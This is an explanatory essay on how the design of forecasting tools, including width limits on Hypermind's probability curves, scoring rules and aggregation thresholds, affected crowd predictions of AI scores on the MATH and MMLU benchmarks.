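# How the way forecasts are collected affects predictions of AI benchmark progress

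## How people are asked to forecast AI benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI systems. In recent years, several organisations have asked expert panels, contest entrants and traders on prediction markets to forecast these scores months or years ahead, partly to learn how fast informed people expect AI to improve. Some of the best-known forecasts were far below the scores that AI systems later reached. Mistaken beliefs about AI could explain these errors, but so could the elicitation interface, which is everything a forecaster sees and uses when answering, including the question's wording, the input tool, any data on display and the answers the tool permits. Organisers have seldom changed the interface while keeping everything else the same, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

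### One question in five forms

In December 2021, Barnett asked users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, to predict the highest score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, by the start of 2025 (*What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, 2021). The highest score was 94.8%. Organisers can ask a question like this in quite different forms.

The simplest way to collect a forecast is to ask for a single predicted score, such as 60%. A threshold question instead sets the score and asks for the probability that AI will pass it. One example is *A model/ensemble of models will achieve >90% on the MATH dataset*, a question that also rules out calculators.

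Another option is to ask forecasters for quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. The median is the 50% quantile. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that he gave a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5% for the best MATH score in 2024. This means he saw a 50% chance of a score above 80.7% and a 5% chance of a score above 97.5%.

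Forecasters can also draw the whole distribution. Metaculus has users drag a slider to shape a bell curve, and some other tools cap the curve's standard deviation. The last form is a market price, which doesn't require traders to state a probability. If a contract pays $1 when the best score passes 90%, a trader who thinks this is 70% likely expects to profit by buying below 70 cents, and observers read the price as the crowd's probability.

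A full probability curve determines a forecaster's answers to the other forms of question, but not vice versa. Suppose two forecasters both centre a bell curve on 60%, one with a standard deviation of 5 points and the other with 15. The standard deviation measures spread, and a bell curve puts about two thirds of its probability within one standard deviation of its centre. Each forecaster's 90% interval, the range they think has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the centre. It runs from about 52% to 68% for the first forecaster and from about 35% to 85% for the second.

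Two forecasters, one with a wide distribution and one with a narrow one, both answer 60% when asked for a single number. When asked for the probability that the score will pass 80%, the wide forecaster answers 9% and the narrow one about 0.003%. An organiser who collects only single numbers will miss this disagreement. If the organiser's tool allows a standard deviation of at most 5, it will record the wide forecaster's distribution as a narrow one.

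### MATH and MMLU

Most of the early cases involve two benchmarks. One is MATH, introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 5,000 reserved for the test. In a typical problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he could pick. (There are seven: one all-yellow pair and six pairs of two colours.) The system must write its own answer, without multiple-choice options, and a program checks for an exact match after allowing for equivalent ways of writing the same number.

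The best model in the paper scored 6.9%. For people forecasting in 2021, this was the current score, meaning the best published result at the time. For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

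The paper also made a conditional forecast. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that, if the trend held, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. GPT-3, the largest model tested, had under 2 × 10¹¹. The paper called scaling that far impractical and concluded that large gains would need new algorithms. This left open the possibility of new algorithms, but it gave a forecaster who read the paper in 2021 a reasonable basis for predicting low scores.

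*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. One question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100, and offers 75, 76 (the correct answer), 22 and 23. Blind guessing among four options earns 25%, so the useful part of the scale starts there. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%. The paper's estimate for experts, 89.8%, uses the 95th percentile of real exam-takers where those figures existed and educated guesses where they did not.

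The rules for which results count can matter as much as the problems. The best MATH result as of 30 June 2023 was 69.6%. By August, GPT-4 with a tool for running code had reached 84.3%, and readers of Steinhardt's post argued over whether such a result should count. One of them, who had helped to collect the human scores, replied that a comment under Barnett's question had excluded calculators since early 2022, because a program can try a thousand candidate answers. He added that Steinhardt's own question on Metaculus might lack the restriction. A forecaster who assumed the wrong rule could therefore miss by many points despite being right about the technology.

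MMLU and MATH are no longer useful for measuring frontier systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are close to the highest level observed and do not reliably distinguish those models. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, leading models meet or exceed the human baseline on MMLU, and a harder successor with ten options per question separates them better. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no score for MMLU or for MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. It adds that a missing score alone does not prove saturation, since a developer can also leave out a benchmark for reasons of cost or positioning.

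### Calibration and scoring rules

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and about 90% of outcomes fall inside the 90% intervals. Hypermind (2026), a company that runs prediction markets and forecasting contests, reports a calibration error below one percentage point for its markets.

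One or two outcomes are too few to establish whether forecasts are well calibrated. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, users forecast scores for several dates. The middle half of the crowd's distribution for what appears to be the June 2023 date ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, and the result, 69.6%, fell just below that range. Even a perfectly calibrated crowd would see results fall outside its middle half about half the time, so this miss is weak evidence of poor calibration. Steinhardt's forecasts for the same date did well, with the outcomes at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, but he cautioned that this was a sample of two.

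A forecaster can be well calibrated but useless, for example by giving the same very wide range for every benchmark. Contest organisers therefore prefer a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score or payment when they report what they believe. An organiser can easily choose a rule that lacks this property, such as paying forecasters, in dollars, the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = $0.58 if they say so, but $0.70 if they claim to be certain it will happen.

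The logarithmic score gives forecasters the highest expected score when they report the probability they believe. It equals the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better. A forecaster who believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p* expects a score of *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* = *q*. For a forecast given as a curve over possible benchmark scores, the logarithmic score for an outcome *x* is ln *f*(*x*), where *f* is the forecast's probability density.

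The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) works with cumulative probabilities. Let *F*(*y*) be the forecaster's probability that the outcome is at or below *y*. After the fact, the ideal curve would be a step, 0 for every value below the actual outcome *x* and 1 from *x* upwards. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the forecast and this step over the whole scale:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*y*) − **1**[*y* ≥ *x*])² d*y*

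Here **1**[*y* ≥ *x*] is the step function. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the units of the question, here percentage points. If someone gives a single number with no spread, the score is the distance between that number and the outcome. This scoring rule is also proper.

The two invented forecasters show how differently the scoring rules treat an outcome far in the tail. Both centred their curves on 60%. The log scores below are calculated with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

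| Actual score | Log score, narrow (SD 5) | Log score, wide (SD 15) | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 80% | −5.9 | 0.1 | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| 90% | −15.9 | −1.0 | 27.2 | 21.8 |

If the outcome is 60%, the narrow forecaster wins under both rules, as he should. If it is 80%, four of his standard deviations from the centre, he loses under both. His CRPS is then only about a third worse than his rival's, but his log score is far worse. This is because the log penalty on a bell curve grows with the square of the distance in standard deviations, while the CRPS, far from the centre, grows by about one point for each point of error. A tool that forces people to draw narrow curves will therefore hurt their log scores far more than their CRPS, and two analysts using different rules could reach quite different verdicts on how badly the same crowd did.

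Metaculus adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every curve to prevent extreme log scores, according to its *Scores FAQ*. In the example, this would raise the narrow forecaster's score from −15.9 to about −4.6.

Markets can use the same mathematics. On some platforms, an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, takes the other side of every trade. With the standard logarithmic formula, a trader who moves an outcome's price from *p* to *p′* earns *b* ln(*p′*/*p*) if that outcome occurs, where *b* is a constant that sets the stakes. This is *b* times the amount by which the trader improved the log score of the crowd's forecast.

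In practice, forecasting platforms can reward people for misreporting their beliefs or skipping questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that the scoring rule then in use on Good Judgment Open, a large public forecasting site, was not proper, because in some situations people with correct beliefs could expect a better score by entering a much higher probability. They also showed that a rule that rewards honest forecasts on a single question can reward skipping questions when scores are averaged. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, and lower is better. On an event with probability *q*, even a forecaster who knows *q* exactly expects a score of *q*(1 − *q*). Someone who wants to protect an average of 0.16 would therefore do best to skip every question where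 the probability lies between 20% and 80%. When a Metaculus tournament paid only the top few places, entrants also had a reason to distort their probabilities to improve their chance of winning a prize.

### Why a gap between platforms does not reveal an interface effect

Steinhardt compared several crowds that had forecast scores on MATH and MMLU. He ranked Metaculus about level with himself, and Hypermind last. The crowds differed in much besides the website they used, so the websites may not explain the ranking.

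The forecasters answered at different times. Steinhardt used the Metaculus forecast from 17 July 2022, while Hypermind's contest closed on 14 August. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a months-long contest on global risks, forecasters typically submitted their first answers in July and their final ones in October. Timing matters a lot because the best score rises in jumps. Minerva, a Google model announced at the end of June 2022, raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50%, so forecasters who knew about it started from a much higher score than those who didn't. Timing also matters within a single question. The crowd's last median on Barnett's question was 95%, almost exactly right, but forecasters could revise their answers until the day the question closed.

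Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer than the Metaculus crowd and still missed badly on MMLU, so a lack of published information does not explain that gap. If the Hypermind interface caused the miss, it is unclear why it did no similar harm on MATH, where Steinhardt judged that Hypermind's forecasters had done better than Metaculus.

The participants also differed. The tournament separated superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments) from domain experts chosen for their knowledge of AI. Its organisers had asked about 2024 and 2030 rather than 2023, so Steinhardt could not score the answers against actual results and compared them with a later Metaculus forecast instead. The experts looked better by that measure. He suspected that experts who bother to register forecasts are more likely to be right, and that even a small payment had produced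 more careful answers than the informal remarks he had heard from researchers a year earlier. Both guesses concern the participants and their pay rather than the input tools.

A crowd forecast, which combines many people's answers into one, can also leave out private knowledge. One reader who had entered both the Hypermind contest and the tournament wrote that he skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Another reader objected that forecasting contests ought to welcome such information. Whether people with such knowledge take part depends on their employers and their consciences, and their participation could easily change a small crowd's forecast more than the design of a slider would.

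Comparing question formats within one platform can also mislead. Hypermind reports a skill score, the improvement over chance, of 50.2% for its yes/no markets and 38.4% for those with several possible answers. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap could come from the format or from one set being harder.

A clean test would change one feature and hold the rest fixed. An organiser could recruit 200 forecasters and randomly assign half to a tool with a width limit and half to the same tool without one. Everyone would get the same wording, background data, pay and deadline, and the organiser would choose the scoring rule in advance. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Alternatively, the same people could use both tools on the same day. The order would be random because a first answer is likely to move the second closer to it. Among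 the well-known exercises, the AI Impacts surveys come closest to this kind of test, since their organisers varied the wording at random.

Such an experiment would immediately show whether the feature changes people's forecasts. It would take much longer to learn whether the feature makes them more accurate, because accuracy depends on outcomes, and outcomes on different benchmarks tend to move together. For example, in June 2023 GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, and a version of it with extra training held the record on MATH. A forecaster who underestimated GPT-4 would have been too low on both benchmarks, and an analyst who treated the two errors as independent would have overstated the evidence.

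## Hypermind, 2021–2022: forecasts with a limit on their width

In August 2021, forecasters on Hypermind began predicting AI scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four years. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had commissioned the questions with his research group. The crowd's forecasts for June 2022 missed badly on two benchmarks. Long before the results came out, at least one entrant had complained that the input tool stopped him from entering forecasts as wide as he wanted. The contest is therefore a good case for studying how much a width limit can harm forecasts.

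### The questions, the tool and the prizes

*Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (Steinhardt, 2021) describes six questions, two about the geopolitics of AI and four about future capabilities. Each capability question was about the best score on one benchmark as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 and adversarial CIFAR-10. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short videos. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a system can still classify small images after someone has altered them to fool it, and Steinhardt treated it as a measure of safety as well as ability.

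Entrants gave their forecasts as probability curves. *Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables* (Servan-Schreiber and Balick, 2021), a technical note by two Hypermind staff members, describes the platform's input tool as of May 2021. Users set the curve's mode (its peak), standard deviation and skew (which makes one tail longer than the other) by typing in numbers or moving a pair of cursors. These three settings were enough for many beliefs, but the curve could have only one peak, so someone who thought "probably about 12%, but perhaps 50% if a laboratory makes a breakthrough" couldn't enter that directly.

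Each of the six questions had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over its four dates, for a total of $30,000. The organisers weighted the money towards the later years, with $3,000 for 2022 and $12,000 for 2025. Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60–70 and calculated an average payout of about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per date. If the organisers split the 2022 money evenly among the questions, the average for that year was only about $8 per question, and each question required a good deal of reading about an unfamiliar benchmark.

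The contest was open to anyone until the end of September, so the entrants were not a selected group of superforecasters, although Steinhardt described them as professional forecasters. Hypermind typically pays professional forecasters by a proper scoring rule. Entrants had little reason to share what they knew, since one person's winnings reduced everyone else's.

For MATH, where the best score was then 6.9%, the crowd predicted 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt found these numbers surprisingly high. He wrote that his own estimate for 2025 would have been very uncertain, but that his range still might not have reached 50%.

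### The June 2022 results

| Benchmark | Crowd forecast | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast | Inside the crowd's 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |

AI systems improved faster than the crowd expected on three benchmarks and more slowly on adversarial CIFAR-10. On MATH, the 2022 result almost matched the crowd's forecast for 2025.

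Two misses out of four isn't overwhelming evidence of bad calibration by itself. If the four outcomes were independent, a perfectly calibrated crowd would still miss at least two with its 90% intervals about 5% of the time. A double miss is more likely than that because MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models. But both results were far out in the tails, where the crowd had put almost no probability, and that matters more than the number of misses.

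The MATH miss also depended on the resolution date. Google released Minerva's 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved, and Steinhardt was told that this was a coincidence. Had the contest used 29 June, when the record was still about 7%, the crowd's 12.7% would have been too high by about 6 points instead of too low by 38. The timing doesn't excuse the forecast, since a good forecaster allows for the chance of a jump. But in June 2022 the question could have resolved at either of two quite different scores, with little chance of one in between, and a curve with one hump describes that situation poorly.

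### The complaint about width

Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record on several platforms, published his predictions early in the contest, along with a list of criticisms. He objected that Hypermind's limits on standard deviation seemed arbitrary, varied from question to question, and made both his forecasts and the crowd's much too narrow. Without the limits, he would have given all his forecasts longer tails. He told readers to look mostly at his medians, and called it a waste to run a contest with prize money and not learn how long people's tails really were.

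This complaint is more valuable than most explanations of failed forecasts because he made it before any questions had resolved, so he wasn't excusing a poor result. *Forecasting Newsletter September 2021* (2021), published on 1 October, linked to what appears to be Lifland's rundown of his predictions for the contest, nine months before the first questions were due to resolve. Steinhardt had noticed the same problem in August 2021. He gave the crowd's confidence range for MATH in 2025 as roughly 40% to 60% and warned that restrictions on input might have made it artificially narrow.

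Later recollections support this. In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, another participant recalled that an earlier version of the tool had capped the width of distributions and "massively constrained some predictions", though he didn't say which.

The width limit affected at least some answers, but it is hard to say how many because nobody seems to have counted the entrants who reached the maximum on each question. Hypermind could have done this from its own records.

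When Lifland forecast MMLU, he wrote in his notes, "Why is the max SD so low???" After the results came in, he guessed there was a 40% chance that a free choice of distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, and said it might have done the same for the crowd. He was reconstructing what he would have entered a year earlier, and he already knew the outcome. His note is better evidence, because it shows that the limit bothered him on this question before he had any reason to defend himself.

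### How wide the curves needed to be

The actual limits are unknown. Servan-Schreiber and Balick mention a minimum standard deviation for each question but give no maximum. Calculating how wide a forecast had to be to include the results still shows how low a limit would have had to be to do harm. The illustrative figures below treat the crowd's forecast as the centre of a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

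To put a result at the 95th percentile, the upper edge of a 90% interval, the standard deviation must equal the size of the miss divided by 1.645:

MMLU: (67.5 − 57.1) / 1.645 ≈ 6.3 points

MATH: (50.3 − 12.7) / 1.645 ≈ 22.9 points

The table shows the probability of scores at least as high as the real ones under curves of different widths. The last column shows how much of each MATH curve's probability is below 6.9%, the best score when the contest began.

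| Standard deviation | Chance of 67.5% or more on MMLU | Chance of 50.3% or more on MATH | Share of MATH curve below 6.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.9% | less than one in a trillion | 12% |
| 6.3 points | 5% | about one in a billion | 18% |
| 10 points | 15% | 0.01% | 28% |
| 15 points | 24% | 0.6% | 35% |
| 22.9 points | 32% | 5% | 40% |

A standard deviation of 6.3 points is quite ordinary for MMLU. In 2021 the best score was 49.8% and might have risen by a few points or by twenty, so a forecaster could easily have wanted a curve that wide. If Hypermind's limit was 4 or 5 points, it could have left the result outside an interval that would otherwise have included it. Lifland expected slower progress than the crowd did, so his own curve would have needed to be somewhat wider.

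For MATH, however, raising the limit would not have been enough. The forecaster needed a curve of a different shape to give 50.3% a reasonable chance. No sensible forecaster would have drawn a normal curve centred on 12.7% with a standard deviation of 22.9 points, even if the tool had allowed it. That curve puts 29% of its probability below zero, where no score can be. It puts 40% below the existing record of 6.9%, which is nearly as absurd because a record can't go down.

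One suitable shape is a mixture, a weighted sum of two curves. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% of the weight to a narrow curve centred just above 12%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and 10% to a curve for a possible breakthrough, centred on 50.3% with a standard deviation of 15 points. The median of the combined forecast is still 12.7%. Half of the breakthrough curve, or 5% of the total probability, lies above the actual result of 50.3%, which is therefore at the 95th percentile. Almost none of the probability lies below zero. The standard deviation of the whole forecast is about 13 points, much less than the 22.9 required with a normal curve.

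A forecaster with these beliefs would have had trouble expressing them on Hypermind. The skew setting would have helped by stretching the right-hand tail, but a curve with only one peak cannot put 90% of the probability near 12% and have a second peak near 50%. Lifland had a similar problem on a question about computing power, where he wanted a longer right tail and a slightly lower mean but couldn't find a way to enter both.

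Restrictions on shape can also shift the centre of a forecast. Suppose the forecaster just described must use a normal curve with a fixed standard deviation and wants the best expected logarithmic score. The expected score is highest when the curve is centred on the forecaster's mean, which is about 16%. An organiser who takes the centre as the forecaster's median would then record 16% instead of 12.7%. Lifland's advice to rely on the medians is therefore only partly safe. The distortion in this example is upward, so it doesn't help to explain why the crowd's forecast for MATH was too low.

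The crowd's combined curve can be wider than the limit on each person's curve. If an organiser averages the curves, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the result is the average variance of the individual curves plus the variance of their means. For example, suppose a tool limits each curve's standard deviation to 5 points, and everyone uses the full 5. If half the entrants centre their curves on 50% and half on 70%, the combined forecast has a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or about 11 points. Disagreement among forecasters can therefore make up for some of the width lost to the limit. The limit does the most harm when everyone starts from the same current score and extrapolates in the same way, because their curves then coincide.

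If Steinhardt's range of 40% to 60% for MATH in 2025 was a 90% interval, the crowd's forecast had a standard deviation of about 6 points. If Hypermind also simply averaged the individual curves, the same formula implies that their standard deviations were typically no more than about 6 points. That is very narrow for a score almost four years away, on a benchmark where the crowd expected a rise of 45 points. A low limit on width could explain this, but so could overconfident forecasters who never reached the limit.

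Here a higher limit could have helped a good deal, even with the centre of the forecast unchanged. A normal curve centred on 52% needs a standard deviation of 26 points to put the 94.8% in Barnett's question at its 95th percentile. Because 52% is near the middle of the scale, only about 2% of that curve's probability falls below zero and 3% above 100%, so a forecaster could reasonably have drawn it.

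### Did the limit cause the misses?

Steinhardt reviewed the first year's results and considered three possible reasons for the crowd's poor forecasts: the pay was low, the tool restricted the forecast curves, and the entrants might not have been skilled enough at this kind of question. He thought all three were plausible but argued, mostly with evidence from the MATH benchmark, that progress would have been surprising even without them.

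Lifland had complained about the limit in general but not about his MATH forecast for 2022. Steinhardt believed that the outcome, 50.3%, was even more of an outlier for Lifland than for the crowd, but the chart he posted to show this was for a different question. Lifland posted the right chart, conceded that it looked hardly better, and called his prediction quite poor. He confirmed that his MATH forecast had not reached the maximum standard deviation. If the tool had let him combine several distributions, as Metaculus does, he would probably have given high scores more weight, but he was 90% sure that the outcome would still have been above his 95th percentile.

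This is strong evidence, but only about one person. Lifland never reached the limit on width, so it did not narrow his forecast. The restriction to a single hump may have narrowed it, but by his own account it made little difference. The mixture example also suggests this. Someone who saw a 10% chance of a breakthrough to around 50% would have had good reason to widen a single curve towards 13 points, or as far as the tool allowed. Lifland stopped short of the maximum, so either the maximum was generous on this question or he gave such a breakthrough much less than a 10% chance.

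Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record and a particular interest in AI. They used Elicit, a tool that placed no constraints on the shape of their distribution. They gave only about a 25% chance that AI would score above 50.3% on MATH in 2026, a score it actually reached in June 2022.

The comparison is stronger in one respect than Steinhardt presented it. The Hypermind crowd had a median of 52% for June 2025, so even with the restricted tool it gave at least even odds to a score that Samotsvety considered unlikely even by 2026. Experienced forecasters therefore expected slow progress on MATH even without Hypermind's tool.

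It is weaker in two other ways. First, Samotsvety's forecast was for 2026, and Steinhardt only presumed that 50.3% would have been much further in the tail of a forecast for 2022. Since the record can't fall, the team must have given reaching 50.3% in 2022 a chance of 25% or less, but the 2026 forecast doesn't show that the chance was under 5%. Second, Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, so his views and the team's forecast are probably not independent evidence, even if he took no part in that forecast.

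Other people who used no tool also expected slow progress. Steinhardt had thought the crowd's numbers for MATH were bold. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. He suspected the median machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the Hypermind crowd, though he had no recorded predictions to check this. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with each other and with the two forecasts above.

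In his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), Lifland attributes his errors mostly to misjudging AI progress. He says he underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models, and gave too little weight to how quickly scores had risen on earlier language benchmarks. On one of these, SuperGLUE, AI passed human performance in about a year and a half. The researcher Owain Evans had made a similar point with LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, where the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. Evans argued that so few people had tried MATH by 2021 that forecasters should have used much wider distributions, with more than a 5% chance of a score as high as 80%. He admitted that this was hindsight. But LAMBADA's first year closely resembles what happened on MATH, and any forecaster could have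 looked it up.

The retrospective also includes a rough comparison of Lifland's forecasts on two tools. On Metaculus, where he could add extra components to his curves, too many outcomes still landed in the 5% of each distribution that he had considered least likely. He concluded that his tails were, on average, too short. His answers to yes/no questions showed no such problem. The Metaculus questions covered many subjects besides AI, so the results don't show what he would have entered for MATH or MMLU. But they do suggest that some of the narrowness of his Hypermind forecasts was his own and would have remained with a better tool. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, judged that his readers were also probably overconfident, even though they could choose 90% intervals of any width.

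The width limit probably contributed very little to the miss on MATH. Lifland didn't reach the limit, a wider normal curve would not have made sense, and skilled people without the restriction were just as pessimistic. On MMLU, however, the limit may well have turned a near miss into a bad one, since the required width was modest and Lifland complained about the maximum at the time. Steinhardt's replies hardly address MMLU, because the forecasts he cites from Lifland and Samotsvety were both about MATH.

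Even on MMLU, letting forecasters choose the width of their forecasts freely would mainly have changed how confident the crowd looked. Wider forecasts would have reduced the penalty under a scoring rule and might have brought the result inside the 90% interval, but the central forecast would still have been about 10 points too low.

Low pay and lack of skill may explain that. Steinhardt later wrote that the forecasters he got through Hypermind seemed not especially good at AI questions, or else weren't trying hard enough. Lifland came 70th of 146 on the contest's 2022 leaderboard, slightly above average, despite missing badly on two questions, so most of the others had evidently missed them too. Either a shared mistaken view of AI or the restrictive tool they all used could explain this.

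### How aggregation can remove tails

Forecasts can lose their tails after people have entered them. Hypermind ran a separate contest on the state of AI in 2030, and Servan-Schreiber and Balick describe the unusual way it combined answers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, gave Hypermind a $121,124 contract for an AI forecasting tournament on hardware, benchmarks, research and economic impact. That tournament may well be the same contest.

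The method identifies answers that are "surprisingly popular", meaning more common than the crowd expects. Each entrant draws two curves, one for their own forecast and one for what they think the crowd will forecast. The idea is that people with special knowledge often realise that others lack it, so if an answer gets more support than people predicted, some of its supporters probably have such knowledge.

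The original version of the method, by Prelec, Seung and McCoy, dealt with votes for separate answers. Hypermind adapted it to a continuous scale by cutting the scale into a few hundred narrow bins. For each bin *i*, the program calculates

*V*(*i*) = fcst(*i*) × Σ meta(*j*|*i*) / meta(*i*|*j*), summed over all other bins *j*.

Here fcst(*i*) is the crowd's average probability for bin *i*, and meta(*j*|*i*) is the average probability that entrants whose own forecast includes bin *i* expect the crowd to give bin *j*. A bin gains when its supporters expect the crowd to choose other bins, but the supporters of those bins don't expect the crowd to choose it. After rescaling, the values of *V* form the final curve, and its mean is the single-number forecast.

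A smooth curve gives at least a tiny probability to every bin, so the program needs a cut-off to determine which forecasts "include" a bin. After some experimentation, Hypermind chose a threshold of 5%, described in the note as "rather aggressive". A forecaster who gives a bin less than that counts as not having forecast it.

With a few hundred bins, 5% is a lot of probability for a single bin. The note sets the width of a bin equal to the smallest standard deviation that the input tool allows. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100 and has 200 bins, each half a point wide. A forecaster who draws a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 points gives at least 5% to only the nine bins nearest the centre. These hold about 74% of the probability, and the program ignores the other 26%. With a standard deviation of 4 points, even the central bin gets slightly less than 5%, so the forecaster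 supports no bin, although a 4-point standard deviation is narrow for a forecast about AI nine years ahead.

If Hypermind applied the formula literally, an outcome that all 59 forecasters in the note's example considered possible but unlikely would disappear from the final curve. When no entrant gives a bin 5%, the bin has no supporters whose expectations the program could average. The note treats zero divided by zero as zero, so *V* for that bin is zero.

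Sempere criticised the threshold in the May 2021 issue of his *Forecasting Newsletter*, soon after Hypermind published the note. He thought ignoring unlikely outcomes was a particularly bad idea when forecasting AI in 2030, because those outcomes might matter the most. The 2022 results on MATH supported his objection somewhat, since a jump to 50% was the kind of event that forecasters had given very little probability.

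But the threshold does less permanent damage than a width limit, because Hypermind still had everyone's original curves. Its note also plots a plain combination of them next to the adjusted one. An analyst with those data could lower the threshold and recover the tails. When an input tool doesn't accept a wide forecast, nobody records what the forecaster wanted to enter, and a year later Lifland could only guess what that was.

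## Carlini's quiz and laboratory studies: ranges with no limit on their width

Unlike Hypermind's entrants, some forecasters of AI progress could make their ranges as wide as they liked. Psychologists have long studied ranges of this kind, which are usually too narrow.

### A quiz with a free choice of range

In November 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who joined the AI company Anthropic the following year, put about 30 questions on his website in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). Readers gave a probability for half of them and the low and high ends of a 90% interval for the other half. The questions were about 2027 and 2030 and covered subjects as different as laundry robots and AI company valuations. Readers could skip any question, and Carlini offered to email them every January from 2026 to 2030 about how their predictions were doing.

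In one question, Carlini asked what percentage of participants in a well-known programming contest the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat. When he examined the answers in February 2025, he found that at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever the result.

He could work this out without knowing the outcome. Suppose five people answer "40% to 70%" and five answer "75% to 95%". No result falls in both ranges, so at least five of the ten must be wrong. If all ten had been unsure enough to answer "30% to 98%", they could all have been right.

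This argument is not conclusive for a single question, since half of the respondents might have had misleading evidence. Over many questions, though, calibrated forecasters would be right about 90% of the time, which is impossible if at most half of them can be right on each question. Carlini reported the same overconfidence on all his questions, although the limit of one half applied to the programming question.

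Carlini's method can also miss overconfidence entirely, because it detects overly narrow ranges only when people disagree about where to put them. Suppose all ten people had predicted that the best MATH score in June 2022 would be between 8% and 18%, close to the Hypermind crowd's forecast. Their ranges would have overlapped perfectly, so they could all have been right, but the result was 50.3%, outside every range. The real hit rate (the share of ranges that contain the answer) could therefore be far below one half.

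Carlini pointed out that anyone could have answered "0 to 100", but a reader with no money at stake may have preferred an interesting range to a safe one. The quiz is therefore good evidence that people often choose narrow ranges when free to choose wide ones, but weaker evidence about forecasters whose pay depends on a proper scoring rule.

As of October 2026, the first target year has not begun. On the programming question, Carlini already thought in February 2025 that o3, an OpenAI model, would probably beat more than 90% of participants. Later that year, an OpenAI system outscored every human team at the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest. If such a system counts as off-the-shelf, any range with an upper end well below 100% was too low.

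Carlini's own forecasts are very wide. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful thinking within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways. This was partly because he had misjudged them before, thinking until about 2021 that they were toys with no practical use. He also knew of no physical law that determined where their progress must stop.

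### Asking for a range, or for each end separately

Carlini's readers were not unusual. People's 90% intervals typically contain the true value about half the time, according to *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008). The researchers asked IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the IT industry and the university, so each group knew one subject well. Experts centred their ranges closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but also made them narrower, which lowered it. The two effects cancelled out, so experts were about as overconfident as novices.

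The way researchers ask for a range can change its width considerably. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) compared two ways of asking for an 80% range. One asks for the range directly. The other asks separately for a number that the truth has a 90% chance of exceeding and a number that it has a 90% chance of falling below. Each end leaves out 10%, so both methods should produce the same range.

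People were more overconfident when they gave a range in one go than when they gave its two ends separately. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern reports hit rates, apparently from this research, of 39% for ranges given in one go and 57% for ranges built from separate ends. Both are well below 80%, but asking for the ends separately removed almost half of the shortfall.

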